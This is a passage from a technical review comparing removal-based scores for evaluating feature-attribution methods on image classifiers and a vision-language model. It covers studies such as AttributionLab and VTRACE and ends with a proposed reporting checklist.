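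Their other results depend less on this choice. On 28×28 images of digits and clothing, most methods beat a random map on nearly every score. On ImageNet and the two other collections of large photographs, the methods split into two groups that did well on different scores. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which produce coarse maps, were in one group, and DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients, which produce fine-grained maps, were in the other. (DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, and Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs.) Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the methods split because of this difference in grain. They also found that deletion by pixels and deletion by segments agreed more on small images, where a segment is only a few pixels. This is similar to the CIFAR-10 result for pixel-flipping and Selectivity.

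To compute Impact Coverage, the tester pastes an adversarial patch, a pattern optimised to change the network's answer, into the image and measures how well the most relevant pixels overlap with it. If the answer changes, the patch must have affected the network, so it is a better-founded reference than an outline drawn around an object. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP clearly beat the other methods on this score, but a patch is a single compact shape, which suits coarse maps.

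The ranking of methods can change with the dataset even when the same score is used. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference inputs, which takes much more computation. It beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images under most scores, but on handwritten digits DeepLIFT won on a majority of images under almost all scores. The networks also differed, so either the dataset or the network could have caused the reversal. On FunnyBirds, changing only the network reordered some methods.

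### Checking removal scores against a known answer

Disagreement between two scores about a trained network doesn't alone show which is wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, therefore designed both the images and the network. Designing only the images isn't enough, because a trained network can learn to ignore some of the relevant objects. One network they trained on images with relevant objects in the centre and near the edge reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring those in the centre.

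Their main hand-built network names the commonest colour among several coloured patches on a dark grey background. For each target colour $(R, G, B)$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and each $I$ is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right value in that channel and 0 otherwise. A pixel with all three values right gets 3 − 2 = 1, and any other pixel gets 0. The network then adds up the results over the image, so the logit for a colour is its number of pixels, and each of those pixels contributes equally.

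In this form, the network ignores any colour it doesn't recognise. A second version has extra channels that respond to these colours and feed into the counts through random connections. The two versions behave identically on normal images, but the second can give arbitrary outputs when a removal test introduces a new colour. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score's ranking of the methods and their ranking by agreement with the known answer. Sensitivity-N is similar to faithfulness correlation.

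| Network's response to unknown colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Arbitrary | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that unfamiliar inputs can distort a ranking, because the design isolates the network's response to them. Insertion is affected most, probably because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. The effect may differ in size in trained networks, since Zhang and colleagues chose how strongly their network would respond to unfamiliar inputs.

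The correlations in the first row are also well below 1, but this doesn't necessarily mean the removal scores are flawed. Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with the known answer by an $F_1$ score, which combines precision (the share of relevance on the correct pixels) with recall (how much of the correct area the map covers, weighted by relevance). Suppose a map gives four correct pixels relevances of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and every other pixel 0. Its precision is 1, but the uneven relevances reduce its recall to 1.3/4 = 0.325 and its $F_1$ to 0.49, just below their pass mark of 0.5. The same map gets the best possible deletion score if the test uses the target colour's logit, because all four pixels are removed first and the order among them makes no difference.

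Results also depend on whether the scoring accounts for sign. DeepSHAP passed when Zhang and colleagues counted any relevance on a contributing pixel as correct, but failed when they checked positive and negative contributions separately, because it often gave pixels the wrong sign.

### Two removal scores on vision-language models

A vision-language model writes a response to an image and text. In *Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues compared eight methods for attributing such responses to image patches and words. They tested the methods on Qwen3-VL-8B with six sets of visual reasoning questions. For each question, they kept one response fixed, including its written reasoning, and measured how the response's probability changed as they removed or restored parts of the input. To remove parts, they blurred image patches and replaced words with padding tokens,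 which carry no content.

They report ordinary insertion and deletion, which use only the order of the patches and words, and MAS, which also uses the sizes of the relevances. They ran each test on the image alone and on image and text together. Eight methods make 28 pairs, or 168 over the six datasets. This table counts the reversals in their published scores, excluding ties.

| Change to the test | Pairs reversed, insertion | Pairs reversed, deletion |
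|---|---|---|
| From order only to MAS, image alone | 12 | 17 |
| From image alone to image and text, order only | 24 | 17 |

Switching from insertion to deletion reverses 15 pairs of methods when using the image alone and order only. The reversal counts are modest, corresponding to average values of $\tau$ between about 0.7 and 0.86. Some of the reversed methods are only a few thousandths apart, so their order might switch back with another sample of questions. The agreement is also partly due to the paper's own method, VTRACE, which ranks first every time and so is never in a reversed pair.

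Larger changes in rank also occur. On two of the datasets, attention rollout, which multiplies the model's attention weights across layers, ranks second for insertion but sixth for deletion. This may be because it spreads relevance widely, which tends to help insertion more than deletion, but Yuan and colleagues don't test this.

AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for these models, falls from second to fourth on the MMStar dataset when MAS replaces ordinary insertion. The magnitude penalty lowers its score by 0.171, compared with 0.140 for attention rollout. Yuan and colleagues also rank patches and words by the absolute value of their relevance, which may also contribute to the fall. Under this rule, a patch with strongly negative relevance is among the first removed, although removing it should raise the probability. VTRACE keeps only positive contributions at each step,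 so the rule can't lower its score.

VTRACE may also have an advantage because one of its steps resembles the test used to score it. To set the balance between image and text, it replaces each with padding and measures how much the response's log-probability falls. This can explain only a little of its lead. Without that step, its average deletion score for image and text is 0.200 instead of 0.187, still ahead of the best other method, which averages 0.224. On another model, InternVL3.5-8B, VTRACE lost four of 24 comparisons.

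### Different questions and failed scores

The next table sets the changes side by side. The causes are the likeliest ones, and only AttributionLab tested its cause directly.

| Study | Change | Effect on the results | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stassin and colleagues | Scattered pixels to patches | Agreement on CIFAR-10 but not consistently on ImageNet | Scattered removals leave the surroundings intact |
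| Stassin and colleagues | Replacement value | $\tau$ sometimes below 0.2 for pixel-flipping | Different comparisons, and the network's reaction to the filling |
| Gevaert and colleagues | Photographs to digits | DeepLIFT overtakes DeepSHAP | Unknown; the network changed too |
| Zhang and colleagues | Arbitrary response to unknown colours | Insertion's agreement with the known answer falls from 0.42 to 0.02 | Unfamiliar inputs |
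| Zhang and colleagues | Signs count | DeepSHAP goes from pass to fail | Relevances with the wrong sign |
| Yuan and colleagues | Text removed as well | 24 of 168 pairs reversed for insertion | Methods balance image and text differently |

Some of these disagreements are harmless because the scores measure different things. DeepSHAP can be good at finding the pixels that matter but bad at identifying whether they raise or lower the model's output. A method can also rank image patches well but give too much relevance to words. Removing text and image together can detect this fault, which the image-only test wasn't designed to find. In such cases, averaging the two scores would hide useful information.

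A score has failed if its result depends on something irrelevant to the question it is meant to answer. The clearest case is a score that depends on the network's arbitrary response to unknown colours, because the two versions of the network treat every normal image identically. A score can also fail because it is too noisy. Gevaert and colleagues recomputed a version of faithfulness correlation 100 times on the same images, each time removing 100 random sets of pixels. On large photographs, the results varied much more between runs than when they removed random sets of segments instead. This check can be run on any score without a known correct answer.

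On ordinary networks, the two kinds of disagreement are often hard to tell apart. If a ranking changes when the baseline changes from black to blur, the methods may differ in how well they explain the contrast with black, or the network may be reacting to black rectangles. Sarpong and Commey suggest a procedure for disagreements between attribution methods that would also work for scores. They first check that both methods use the same output and features, then compare their reference inputs and treatment of missing features, then estimate the sampling error, and count only the remaining difference as real disagreement.

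None of these studies scores the same explanations by removal, marked concepts and a surrogate. Gevaert and colleagues combine removal with a marked patch, and FunnyBirds combines removal with marked parts, but neither includes a surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate test partly contradicted a deletion result for HU-MCD. One obstacle to combining all three is that a surrogate needs concept activations, which a pixel map doesn't have. Concept methods could be scored in all three ways on the FunnyBirds images.

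The four comparisons also don't show whether a better score makes an explanation more useful to people. Gevaert and colleagues note that user studies are difficult to set up and may not carry over to other datasets. Yuan and colleagues tested one practical use, though not with people. They trained a smaller model to give extra weight to the words that VTRACE ranked highest in its own responses. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 65.3%, compared with 64.0% when it was trained the same way without the extra weight. They didn't repeat this with the other attribution methods, so the result doesn't show that removal scores predict usefulness.

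### A reporting checklist

Readers can trace a disagreement to its cause only if the papers state their settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

- **The question:** the model and the exact output under explanation, what counts as a feature and how the map was processed for display, and the reference input.
- **The method:** how it represents missing features, the path or sampling scheme, which axioms it satisfies, and the number of samples, random seeds and estimated error.
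- **The evidence:** the result of a randomisation check, at least one faithfulness score and one stability score, and the known weaknesses that apply.

They say it is a proposal, not a standard the field has agreed on. It would settle several of the ambiguities above, such as whether a study used logits or probabilities and whether it discarded signs.

The reporting checklist requires less detail about the scores than about the methods. No item explicitly requires the metric's replacement value for pixels, the number of pixels removed per step or the result for a control. Its example of a complete report, for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, describes the reference input in detail, including a blur of 30 pixels, but lists an insertion score of 0.74 without stating what filled the missing pixels or giving the score for a random order.
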